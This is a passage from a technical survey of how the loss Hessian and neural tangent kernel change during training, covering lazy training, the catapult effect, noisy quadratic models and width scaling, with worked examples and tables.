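| Local constancy | The loss Hessian barely changes over a short stretch of training |
| Width-independence | The loss Hessian may change, but its eigenvalues follow the same course at every width |

A network with two parameters is enough to separate them. Let $f=uv$, with the single input 1 and the target 4, so the loss is $\tfrac12(uv-4)^2$. Training starts from $u=v=1$. The gradient of the output is $(v,u)$ and the model Hessian is

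$$\nabla^2 f=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the same for all values of $u$ and $v$. The kernel is $u^2+v^2$. Under gradient flow, $u$ and $v$ stay equal and both rise to 2, so the kernel goes from 2 to 8.

The kernel changes because the model Hessian, although constant, is not zero. Moving the parameters changes the gradient of the output by the model Hessian times their displacement. Here the parameters move by $(1,1)$, so the gradient changes by $(1,1)$, from $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$, and its squared length quadruples.

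The loss Hessian changes even more. Its eigenvectors on this path are always $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalues $3f-4$ and $4-f$, where $f$ is the output.

| Time | Output $uv$ | Kernel | Loss curvature along $(1,1)$ | Loss curvature along $(1,-1)$ | $2/\text{sharpness}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.27 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| ∞ | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.25 |

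At the start, $G$ contributes a curvature of 2 along $(1,1)$ and $R$ contributes −3, so the loss curves downwards in that direction. By the end the error is zero, so $R$ vanishes and only $G$ is left. The loss now curves most along $(1,1)$, and the direction in which it curved most at the start is flat.

Someone who measured the sharpness before training would conclude that any learning rate below 0.67 is safe. But at $\eta=0.5$, the output goes from 1 to 6.25, 0.10, 0.85, 5.64 and 0.18, and never settles. Every solution has $uv=4$, so $u^2+v^2$ is at least 8 and no solution is stable at a learning rate above 0.25.

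### The same example at larger widths

The natural wide version of this network is $f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_i u_iv_i$. Its model Hessian is still constant, but the eigenvalues are now $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, derived exact update equations for the output and kernel of such networks with one training example. For very small steps, and with the input equal to 1, these become

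$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\Theta r,\qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt}=-\frac{4fr}{m}.$$

Dividing the rate of change of $\Theta$ by that of $f$ shows that $\Theta^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant during training. The starting values and the final output therefore determine the final kernel. If the kernel starts at 2 and the output rises from 1 to 4, for example, the final kernel is $\sqrt{4+60/m}$.

| Width $m$ | Model Hessian eigenvalues | Initial kernel | Final kernel |
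|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | ±0.1 | 2 | 2.14 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | 2 | 2.0015 |

At width 10,000 the network is nearly linear and its kernel is nearly constant. But this behavior depends on width, since the kernel rises by 300% in the narrowest network and by less than 0.1% in the widest.

Kalra and colleagues also cover the maximal-update parameterisation (μP), which scales the weights and learning rate so that every layer's representation keeps changing however wide the network is. For this network, the width drops out of the update equations, but the curvature still changes during training at every width. If networks of different widths start with an output of 1 and a kernel of 2, all of them end with a kernel of 8.

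Noci and colleagues found a similar contrast in two-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Under μP, the sharpness rose along almost the same curve at every width, while under the scaling with a constant kernel limit it was lower in wider networks. They call the first pattern super consistency and link it to the fact that a learning rate tuned on a small μP network also works on a large one. The training loss and the largest kernel eigenvalue did not follow this pattern, and differed more between widths as training went on.

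### Which claims imply which

For squared loss, near-linearity implies constant curvature. Liu and colleagues proved that the kernel is constant if and only if the model is exactly linear in its parameters, and that it stays nearly constant if the model Hessian is small throughout the region training covers. For example, if the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at most 0.01 in size there and the parameters move a distance of 3, the gradient of the output changes by at most 0.03. If the gradient starts with length 2, the kernel value starts at 4 and changes by at most about 0.12. Liu and colleagues also showed that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ in standard networks with a linear output layer.

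A constant loss Hessian does not imply a constant kernel. For example, the model $f=\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$ with a target of zero has loss $\tfrac12(1+\theta^2)$, whose curvature is 1 everywhere even though the model is not linear. If $\theta$ starts at 3 and falls to 0, the kernel falls from 0.9 to 0.

A Hessian that stays fixed throughout training also stays fixed over any short stretch, but small changes over many short stretches can add up. In the $uv$ example, the largest eigenvalue more than doubles by the time the output reaches 3.9, then rises by only 4% as the output goes from 3.9 to 4. A quadratic approximation made late in training can therefore be good even if one made at initialisation is useless. Meterez and colleagues found this pattern in a language model, where the best approximations lasted for 10% of the run.

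Width-independence neither implies constant curvature nor follows from it. In the μP version of the example, the curvature is independent of width but not constant. Two linear models with different numbers of features can each have constant curvature, but with different values.

### The loss Hessian in the kernel regime

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) derived how the whole loss Hessian behaves when the kernel is constant, in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*. They kept the conditions of their kernel theorem but required a smoother nonlinearity. Their results describe the Hessian's moments, where the $k$-th moment is the sum of the $k$-th powers of the eigenvalues. The first moment is therefore the trace, and high moments depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues.

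They proved that the moments of the two parts add up at every point in training:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H^k)\approx\mathrm{Tr}(G^k)+\mathrm{Tr}(R^k),\qquad H=\nabla^2\mathcal L.$$

This works because the product $GR$ goes to zero as the width grows. $R$ is then flat in directions where $G$ has substantial curvature, and vice versa, so the nonzero eigenvalues of $H$ are approximately those of $G$ together with those of $R$.

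For squared loss, every moment of $G$ is constant, because $G$ shares its nonzero eigenvalues with the constant kernel matrix. The residual term $R$ is not constant. With the loss averaged over the examples, its second moment converges to

$$\mathrm{Tr}(R^2)\to\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}r_i\,\Upsilon(x_i,x_j)\,r_j,$$

where $\Upsilon(x,x')$ multiplies each second derivative of the output at $x$ by the same derivative at $x'$ and adds up the products. In the limit $\Upsilon$ does not change during training, so halving every error cuts the second moment to a quarter. (Jacot and colleagues describe this moment as constant in their introduction, which conflicts with their theorem.) All moments of $R$ from the third upwards are zero in the limit.

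The second moment can stay finite while the higher ones vanish, as the wide version of the $uv$ network shows. With an error of −3, $R$ has $m$ eigenvalues of $3/\sqrt m$ and $m$ eigenvalues of $-3/\sqrt m$. Their squares add up to 18 at every width. The largest eigenvalue is 3 at width 1, 0.3 at width 100 and 0.03 at width 10,000, and the sum of the fourth powers is $162/m$. As the network gets wider, the same sum of squares is spread over more directions, each of which becomes flatter.

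Whether the loss Hessian is constant in the kernel regime therefore depends on how one measures it. Its largest eigenvalue is constant in the limit, and so is the largest stable step size. The sum of its squared eigenvalues falls by a finite amount as training removes the errors, however wide the network is. The trace also changes, in a direction that depends on the nonlinearity. For a smoothed ReLU, $R$ adds to the trace on average at initialisation, but for some other nonlinearities it can subtract from it.

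Jacot and colleagues compared their formulas with the average of 250 networks, each with two hidden layers of width 5,000, on 256 shrunken MNIST images. The first four moments matched the predictions, and $R$ visibly affected only the first two, early in training. All of this relies on the kernel staying constant. If the output is scaled down so that the kernel keeps moving at infinite width, they calculate that $R$ dominates the first two moments at initialisation.

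With cross-entropy, even $G$ changes in the kernel regime. Each example's contribution to $G$ carries the weight $\ell_i''$, which for two classes is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This weight is 0.25 when the network is undecided and approaches zero as it becomes confident. (The formula that Jacot and colleagues print peaks at 1/3 because a constant in it is wrong.)

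In the earlier one-example classifier with a constant kernel value of 3, the loss curvature starts at $0.25\times3=0.75$ and falls to 0.57 by $t=1$ and 0.010 by $t=100$. The largest stable step therefore rises from 2.7 to about 200, even though the model is exactly linear. With this loss, a nearly linear model does not necessarily have constant curvature.

### Learning-rate limits

Choosing a learning rate from an initial measurement requires only the largest eigenvalue to stay constant, or at least not to rise. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated this eigenvalue for wide networks with random weights. They used the Fisher information matrix, which equals $G$ for squared loss. In the standard parameterisation, the average eigenvalue shrinks like $1/m$ while the largest grows in proportion to $m$. The loss is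 nearly flat in almost every direction, but a few sharply curved ones force the learning rate to shrink like $1/m$, which agrees with the result of Lee and colleagues.

An initial measurement can also be too cautious. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied the wide $uv$ network with a target of zero, for which the exact updates are

$$f_{t+1}=\Big(1-\eta\Theta_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{m}\Big)f_t,\qquad \Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}\,(\eta\Theta_t-4).$$

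For a network with width 1,000, an initial output of 1 and an initial kernel of 2, the usual limit on the learning rate is $2/2=1$. If $\eta=1.5$ instead, the output at first roughly doubles in size and changes sign at every step, as it would in a linear model. After five steps it is about −19. By then $f^2/m$ is no longer negligible and the kernel has started to fall quickly. One step later the kernel is 0.56, well below the new threshold of $2/1.5=1.33$, and the output shrinks towards the target.

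Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. In their model, it lets training converge at learning rates up to $4/\Theta_0$, where $\Theta_0$ is the initial kernel. In experiments, ReLU networks often trained at learning rates up to about 12 divided by the initial curvature. The number of steps before the kernel falls grows like $\log m$. If width goes to infinity with the number of steps fixed, the kernel never falls, so the infinite-width theory predicts divergence for networks that train successfully.

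### Noisy quadratic models

A noisy quadratic model replaces the whole loss by a quadratic with a constant Hessian and adds random noise to the gradient, to imitate training on small random batches. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used one to predict how optimisers respond to batch size. In a direction with curvature $h$ and gradient noise of variance $c$, the expected loss with batch size $B$ settles at

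$$\frac{\eta c}{2B(2-\eta h)}.$$

With $h=c=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, this floor is 0.026 for a batch size of 1 and 0.0026 for a batch size of 10. A larger learning rate raises the floor, though up to $\eta=1/h$ training also reaches it sooner. The formula explains why methods that speed up progress but add noise, such as momentum, help mainly with large batches. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in real networks.

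This use needs all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors to stay constant for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by citing the theorems and experiments on wide networks. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) make a weaker assumption in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. They use a noisy quadratic to explain why the ranking of optimisers changes with batch size, but treat it as a local approximation, so they test its predictions soon after a change of batch size instead of at the end of training.

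Other recent work models complete training runs with a quadratic loss. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, assume a fixed list of curvatures that decline as a power law, each belonging to one direction, and model a larger network as one that can train along more of these directions. After fitting this system to small language models, they predicted the losses of models that used up to 1,000 times as much computation. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a simple model based on a quadratic loss predicts transformer loss curves for different learning-rate schedules and model sizes. These results show that the quadratic is useful for forecasting, but they are weak evidence that the real Hessian is constant. Li and Maddison obtain their curvatures by fitting loss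 values, so the fitted list could reflect the average effect of a changing Hessian.

### Effective dimension

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use the loss Hessian to estimate how many parameters the data have determined. With eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and a constant $z>0$, the effective dimension is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

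An eigenvalue much larger than $z$ counts as almost one parameter, and one much smaller than $z$ counts as almost none. Maddox and colleagues found that, among networks with similarly low training loss, those with a lower effective dimension tended to do better on new data.

The effective dimension depends on when one measures the Hessian. In the $uv$ example with $z=1$, the trained network has eigenvalues 8 and 0 and an effective dimension of 0.89. Halfway through training, both eigenvalues are 2 and the effective dimension is 1.33. At the start, the eigenvalue of −1 makes a denominator zero, so the formula is undefined.

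Maddox and colleagues compute the eigenvalues after training and cite earlier evidence that these grow during training. They relate the formula to the Laplace approximation, which represents uncertainty about the parameters by a bell curve centered on the best-fitting values. The Hessian at those values sets the curve's width in each direction. The approximation requires the curvature to stay roughly constant across the plausible parameter values near the solution, but it can be accurate even if the curvature changed a great deal during training.

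## Why the model Hessian shrinks as width grows

How much the tangent kernel can change depends on the size of the model Hessian and on how far the parameters move. As width grows, the distance the parameters must move to fit the targets does not shrink, but the Hessian does. Liu and colleagues traced the Hessian's shrinkage to the way a network adds up its units. Their explanation also shows which wide networks never get a constant kernel.

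### From the Hessian to the kernel

The norm of the model Hessian, $\|\nabla^2f\|$, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, ignoring sign. If it is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance $R$ of the initial parameters $\theta_0$, the gradient at any input changes by at most $\varepsilon R$ in that region. Applying this to both gradients in the kernel gives

$$\big|\Theta_\theta(x,x')-\Theta_{\theta_0}(x,x')\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon R\,\big(\|\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\|+\|\nabla f_\theta(x')\|\big).$$

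As long as the gradients have lengths of order one, the kernel therefore changes by at most order $\varepsilon R$.

A model's kernel is exactly constant only if the model is linear in its parameters. To prove this, Liu and colleagues set $x'=x$, which makes the kernel the squared length of the gradient. If the kernel is constant, the gradient of $f$ has the same length $c$ everywhere. Moving a distance $s$ in parameter space can then raise $f$ by at most $cs$, and following the gradient uphill for that distance raises it by exactly $cs$. No shorter route can reach the same end point, so every path that follows the gradient is a straight line. The rest of the proof shows that the level sets of $f$ are flat, which makes $f$ linear.

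This argument holds only if the kernel is constant over the whole parameter space. The function $\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2}$ has gradient norm 1 everywhere except at the origin, so its kernel is constant in any region that avoids the origin, even though its Hessian is nonzero there. A kernel that stays constant during one training run therefore does not prove that the model Hessian is zero along that run.

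### One hidden layer

Liu and colleagues begin with a network that takes a single number $x$ as input,

$$f_\theta(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(u_ix).$$

The output weights $v_i$ are fixed at $1$ or $-1$, and only the hidden weights $u_i$ train, starting from standard Gaussian draws. The first derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,v_i\,\sigma'(u_ix)\,x.$$

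Each one contains only its own weight $u_i$, so differentiating it with respect to any other weight gives zero. The Hessian is therefore diagonal, and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,v_i\,\sigma''(u_ix)\,x^2,\qquad \|\nabla^2f\|=\frac{x^2}{\sqrt m}\max_i|\sigma''(u_ix)|.$$

For tanh, the second derivative never exceeds $4/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.77$ in size. With input 1, the norm of the Hessian is at most $0.77/\sqrt m$.

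The gradient behaves differently. Its squared length,

$$\|\nabla f\|^2=\frac{x^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma'(u_ix)^2,$$

is an average over the units, so it settles at a fixed value as $m$ grows. For tanh and input 1 that value is about 0.464, which makes the gradient about 0.68 long. The last column of the table applies the kernel bound to parameters that move a distance of up to 3.

| Width $m$ | Bound on the Hessian norm | Gradient length | Largest possible rise in the kernel |
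|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.68 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.68 | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00077 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The bound still scales as $1/\sqrt m$ when the output weights are trained as well. Each unit then contributes a $2\times2$ block to the Hessian instead of a single entry, because $v_i$ and $u_i$ multiply each other. For tanh and input 1, this raises the bound at initialisation from $0.77/\sqrt m$ to about $1.24/\sqrt m$.

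### The largest entry and the length

Nothing in calculus makes second derivatives shrink faster than first derivatives as a model grows. The reason lies in how the output depends on the hidden units. Write $h_i=\sigma(u_ix)$ for the value of unit $i$. The derivative of the output with respect to $h_i$ is $v_i/\sqrt m$, so the list of these derivatives has

$$\text{largest entry}=\frac1{\sqrt m},\qquad \text{Euclidean length}=\sqrt{m\cdot\frac1m}=1.$$

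The size of the Hessian depends on the list's largest entry, while the size of the gradient depends on the list's Euclidean length. By the chain rule, the Hessian is a sum of the units' own Hessians, each multiplied by one entry of the list. Each unit has its own weight, so these Hessians occupy different positions in the matrix, and the norm of the sum is the largest norm of any single term. The gradient is also a sum over units, but its terms are perpendicular, so its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths, which is of order one.

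At width 10,000, moving the parameters a total distance of 1, spread evenly, moves each weight by 0.01. To first order, one unit changes the output by $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$ times the unit's slope. If the weights move so that these changes all have the same sign, the 10,000 units together change the output by an amount of order one. The second-order change from one unit is at most $\tfrac12\times0.01\times0.01^2\times0.77$, so all the units together contribute at most 0.004.

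Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of Wide Neural Networks is an Emerging Property*, showed that this has little to do with neural networks as such. They add up $m$ arbitrary smooth models that share no parameters, and divide by a factor $s(m)$ that keeps the total at order one. If no model's gradient changes by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance, the second-order part of the total is at most

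$$\frac{\beta R^2}{2\,s(m)}$$

within a distance $R$. For models with random signs, $s(m)$ is of order $\sqrt m$. The argument requires that no single model dominates. If one output weight in the tanh network were $\sqrt m$ instead of 1, for example, that unit would keep its full curvature at any width.

Units in the later layers of a deep network share parameters because they all depend on every earlier layer, so their curvatures might add up. The 2022 paper shows that the gradients of the units within a layer become perpendicular as the widths of the earlier layers go to infinity. The argument for separate models then applies one layer at a time.

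### An exact solution

The wide $uv$ network, $f=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_iu_iv_i$, makes it possible to follow the whole process exactly. Let every $u_i$ start at 1, half of the $v_i$ at 1 and the other half at $-1$. The output starts at 0 and the kernel at 2. Since $\Theta^2-4f^2/m$ stays constant under gradient flow, as noted earlier, the kernel is

$$\Theta=2\sqrt{1+f^2/m}.$$

The weights also have an exact solution. With error $r$, they obey

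$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\frac{r}{\sqrt m}\,v_i,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\frac{r}{\sqrt m}\,u_i.$$

Adding and subtracting these equations shows that training multiplies every sum $u_i+v_i$ by a common factor $e^s$ and every difference $u_i-v_i$ by $e^{-s}$, where $s$ depends only on the integral of the error over training time. So a unit that starts at $(1,1)$ moves to $(e^s,e^s)$, and one that starts at $(1,-1)$ moves to $(e^{-s},-e^{-s})$. Summing the units' contributions gives $f=\sqrt m\,\sinh 2s$, which determines $s$.

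For a target of 3, training ends at the following values. The last column is the part of the final output that the linearised network misses at the same parameters.

| Width $m$ | Final kernel | Largest change in one weight | Total distance moved | Second-order part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.61 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 2.09 | 0.16 | 2.10 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 2.0009 | 0.015 | 2.12 | 0.0003 |

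The kernel changes much less than the general bound allows. At width 10,000 it rises by 0.0009, while the bound allows a rise of about 0.06. The gradient changes by about as much as the bound allows, but the change is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and so hardly affects its length. The change is nearly perpendicular because the contributions of units with positive and negative $v_i$ cancel. The random signs in the tanh network have the same effect, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' measurements in trained networks, where the change was of order $1/m$ rather than $1/\sqrt m$.

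The formula also implies that the kernel rises while the output moves away from zero and falls while the output moves towards zero. Kalra and colleagues call these two cases progressive sharpening and sharpness reduction.

All of this assumes small steps. In the catapult effect of Lewkowycz and colleagues, large steps reduce the kernel by an amount of order one even in a very wide network. With a Hessian of order $1/\sqrt m$, the kernel bound permits this only if those steps move the parameters a distance of order $\sqrt m$. The small Hessian guarantees a nearly constant kernel only while the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting point.

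### The disagreement over lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued that networks behave like linear models more because of the scale of their output than because of their number of parameters. They named this behaviour lazy training.

They start by comparing two effects of a single small step of gradient descent. With one training example, the step reduces the loss by a fraction $2\eta\|\nabla f\|^2$, and it changes the gradient by a fraction of at most $\eta|r|\,\|\nabla^2f\|$. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the gradient has changed much. Apart from a factor of 2, the ratio of the two fractions is

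$$\kappa=|r|\cdot\frac{\|\nabla^2f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

and a value far below 1 guarantees lazy training. (Training can also be lazy if $\kappa$ is large.) In the $uv$ example with target 3, $\kappa$ starts at $1.5/\sqrt m$, which is 0.75 at width 4 and 0.015 at width 10,000.

Chizat and colleagues point out that multiplying the output by a large constant $\alpha$ makes $\kappa$ small without any extra width. The gradient and the Hessian are also multiplied by $\alpha$, so the second factor of $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/\alpha$. If the initial output is zero, the initial error stays the same, so $\kappa$ shrinks like $1/\alpha$ too. In the $uv$ network of width 4 with $\alpha=100$, the original output only has to reach 0.03 for the scaled output to reach 3. The kernel then changes by about 0.01%, less than in the unscaled network of width 10,000. Chizat and colleagues proved that for any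 smooth model with zero initial output, both the distance its parameters move over a fixed training time and the gap between its output and that of its linearisation shrink like $1/\alpha$.

Liu and colleagues accept this result but deny that it explains the original theorem. Networks in the setting of Jacot and colleagues usually start with an output of order one, not zero. Scaling up the output is equivalent to shrinking the targets, which is not done in ordinary training. The error factor in $\kappa$ therefore stays of order one, and the whole reduction in $\kappa$ comes from the small Hessian.

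They also object to the common explanation that wide networks are nearly linear because their parameters barely move. If no gradient along the way is longer than $G$, moving the output from $f_0$ to the target $y$ requires

$$\text{distance moved}\ \ge\ \frac{|y-f_0|}{G}.$$

Adding more parameters does not remove this lower limit. In the $uv$ example at large width, the limit is $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$, which equals the distance the parameters move.

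Individual weights do barely move, as the table shows, so whether the Hessian shrinks with width depends on how one measures movement. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, encountered this while writing a proof of lazy training for two-layer networks in the proof checker Lean. The Hessian norm of such a network shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ when movement is measured by Euclidean distance, but grows like $\sqrt m$ when it is measured by the largest change in any unit, because all units can then move by the full amount at once.

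Euclidean distance and the largest change in any single parameter give the same scaling, provided the Hessian norm matches the measure of movement. The second-order part of the output is at most about the Hessian norm times the square of the movement. With Euclidean distance, the Hessian norm is about $1/\sqrt m$ and the movement is about constant, so the product is about $1/\sqrt m$. With the largest change, the Hessian norm is about $\sqrt m$ and the movement is about $1/\sqrt m$, so the product is $\sqrt m$ times $(1/\sqrt m)^2$, which is again $1/\sqrt m$. Combining the small movement from one measure with the small Hessian norm from the other underestimates the second-order part.

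Chizat and colleagues did not rely on rescaling alone. For two-layer networks whose units average to zero at initialisation, they bounded the expected $\kappa$ by a multiple of

$$\frac1{\sqrt m}+\frac1{m\,a_m},$$

where $a_m$ is the factor in front of the sum over units. With $a_m=1/\sqrt m$, both terms are $1/\sqrt m$, and the reason is the same one that Liu and colleagues give. With $a_m=1/m$, the second term stays at 1 however wide the network is, and the units can keep moving in the limit. Chizat and colleagues are therefore right that near-linearity depends on a choice of scale, because the usual factor $1/\sqrt m$ is such a choice. Liu and colleagues are right that, once one has made this choice, the small quantity is the Hessian and not the error or the total movement.

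Chizat and colleagues also accept that sufficiently wide standard networks become lazy, but argue that networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit. To test this, they trained widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the output scaled up by ten million, which made the networks effectively linear.

| Network | Training accuracy, linearised | Test accuracy, linearised | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
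|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 61.0% | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 91.0% |

Older methods with fixed features had reached 82–84% on the same task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear models, because the linearised networks did not fit their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning: some kernel eigenvalues were so small that the networks learned extremely slowly in the corresponding directions. The experiment is good evidence that these networks do not normally train in the kernel regime, but it does not help explain why very wide networks enter it.

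### Networks that stay nonlinear at any width

If small changes in individual weights were enough to keep the kernel constant, it would not matter what the network did with its output. Liu and colleagues tested this by applying a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the output of a wide network. The Hessian of the new model is

$$\nabla^2\phi(f)=\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top+\phi'(f)\,\nabla^2f.$$

Applying a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the output $f$ gives a model with Hessian $\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \phi'(f)\,\nabla^2 f$. The second term vanishes as the width grows. The first has norm $|\phi''(f)|\,\|\nabla f\|^2$, which depends on the length of the gradient and stays of order one. The new model's kernel is $\phi'(f(x))\,\phi'(f(x'))\,\Theta(x,x')$, where $\Theta$ is the kernel of $f$, so it changes whenever the slope of $\phi$ does.

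Take the $uv$ network of width 10,000 and pass its output through the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-f})$. As $f$ goes from 0 to 3, the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 to 0.045, and the kernel falls from 0.125 to 0.004, a drop of 97%. The kernel of the network without the sigmoid rises by less than 0.05% over the same movement of the same parameters. (Plenk and colleagues avoid this problem with the softmax by counting it as part of the loss.)

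Liu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 60 synthetic points in three classes, at widths from 30 to a million. They recorded the largest relative change in the kernel matrix, averaged over ten runs. With a linear output, the change shrank towards zero as the network got wider. With a softmax or swish function (a smooth relative of the ReLU) on the output, it stayed large at every width. The linear and softmax measurements came from the same training runs, so the two versions had identical parameters throughout.

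Gradient descent can still work when the kernel changes. Liu and colleagues proved that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, a wide network with a nonlinear output still converges exponentially fast if the slope of $\phi$ never comes close to zero. For example, $\phi(z)=2z+\sin z$ has a slope between 1 and 3. The kernel value for an input paired with itself can change by a factor of nine, but no eigenvalue of the kernel matrix falls below the corresponding eigenvalue for the underlying network. The fixed-Hessian assumption would fail for such a network even though training succeeds.

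A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network causes the same problem. Suppose one hidden layer has a single unit with value $b$. Everything after it depends on the input only through $b$, so the network computes $f=g(b)$, and the later layers act as a nonlinear output function applied to $b$. Liu and colleagues analysed a case with the nonlinearity $z^2/2$ in the wide layers, where

$$g''(b)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_jc_j^2.$$

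Here the $c_j$ are the weights leaving the narrow unit and the $a_j$ are the output weights. At initialisation this sum has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt3$ at every width, so it does not vanish. Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the Hessian's norm stays above a positive constant within any fixed distance of the starting point.

They also varied the width of one hidden layer from 3 to 1,000 units while keeping the other two at 10,000. The change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width, so 1,000 units gave about a tenth of the change that 10 units did. The relevant width is therefore that of the narrowest hidden layer. In *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*, Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022) extended the result to feedforward networks with any pattern of connections,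 where the smallest number of inputs to any unit after the first layer replaces width.

### The constant in deep networks

For a fully connected network with a linear output, Liu and colleagues bound the Hessian norm by a constant times $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. As with the bound of Lee and colleagues, the size of the constant matters for the limit only if depth grows too. With $k=L-1$ hidden layers, it includes the factor

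$$k\left(k^2\Lambda^{2k}+k\Lambda^k+1\right),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the most by which any layer can magnify a change in its input. For wide tanh layers with standard Gaussian weights, $\Lambda$ is about 2. The factor is then 146 for two hidden layers, about 129,000 for five and about a billion for ten. Each additional layer multiplies the dominant term by more than 4, so width has to grow by a factor of more than 16 per layer to keep the bound the same. The other factors in the bound can also grow with depth.

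At width 10,000 and with ten hidden layers, the bound is above ten million, which rules out nothing. But it does not show that the Hessian is large. For the network with five hidden layers that Lee and colleagues' linear model tracked closely, this factor divided by $\sqrt m$ is still about 2,800. (That network used ReLUs, which the bound does not strictly cover.)

The bound is so weak because it multiplies worst cases. A wide random layer can double the length of one particular vector, but it leaves the length of a typical vector about the same. Multiplying the worst cases for ten layers gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$, but a vector would grow that much only if each layer turned it toward the direction that the next layer magnifies most. Independent random layers do not align this way. Without nonlinearities, ten very wide layers together magnify even the worst vector by only about 5.3.

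Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations*, showed that part of the exponential growth came from the earlier proof. Their constant is a polynomial in $L$ times $1+\gamma^{2L}$, with

$$\gamma=\sigma_1+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is roughly the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a vector at initialisation, and $\rho$ is how far each layer's weight matrix may move, measured in spectral norm. If $\gamma$ is at most 1, the constant grows only polynomially with depth. The result also covers a much larger region around initialisation than the earlier one.

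However, the condition on $\gamma$ is restrictive because it requires initial weights about half the standard size. In a tanh network without biases, such weights shrink a typical signal by at least half in every layer, so at most about a thousandth remains after ten layers. With standard weights, $\gamma$ is about 2 and the bound is still exponential.

Zhu's computer-checked theorem also requires far more width than its conclusion may need. It guarantees exponential convergence for two-layer tanh networks, but with 16 training inputs the width must be at least $2.5\times10^{15}$. Such conditions are sufficient, and the proof gives no reason to think that narrower networks fail. Showing that a deep network is not nearly linear requires either a lower bound on its Hessian, like the one for the narrow layer, or a direct calculation of how much its kernel changes. Hanin and Nica did this calculation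 for ReLU networks whose depth grows with their width.

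## Infinite-width limits in which the kernel still moves

The kernel of a very wide network stays constant during training because the output is multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width. With a factor of $1/m$ and a larger learning rate to compensate, the network still approaches a well-defined limit as its width grows, but its kernel keeps changing during training. Infinite width alone therefore does not keep the Hessian fixed. Researchers often call the $1/m$ limit "mean-field", which can cause confusion with an older theory of the same name.

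### Two theories called mean-field

The older theory describes networks with random weights before training. Poole, Schoenholz and others at Google Brain developed it by averaging over the units of a wide layer to calculate how similar two inputs are after each layer. This is the recursion for $\Sigma$ also used to calculate $\Theta_\infty$. In the earlier ReLU example, the angle between the two inputs shrinks from 60° to 52.5° after one hidden layer and to 46.8° after two. Bahri and colleagues describe how researchers iterate the recursion to very large depths to predict which initial weights make a deep network trainable.

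This theory does not cover training. To predict training, one must also assume that the kernel stays constant, as in the theorem of Jacot and colleagues. Under that assumption, the initial curvature that Karakida and colleagues calculated for random networks applies to the whole run.

The newer theory is about training. Four groups developed it around 2018: Chizat and Bach, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and the trio of Mei, Montanari and Nguyen. They studied networks with one hidden layer. Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, writes the output of such a network as an average over its units,

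$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\mu(da,dw),$$

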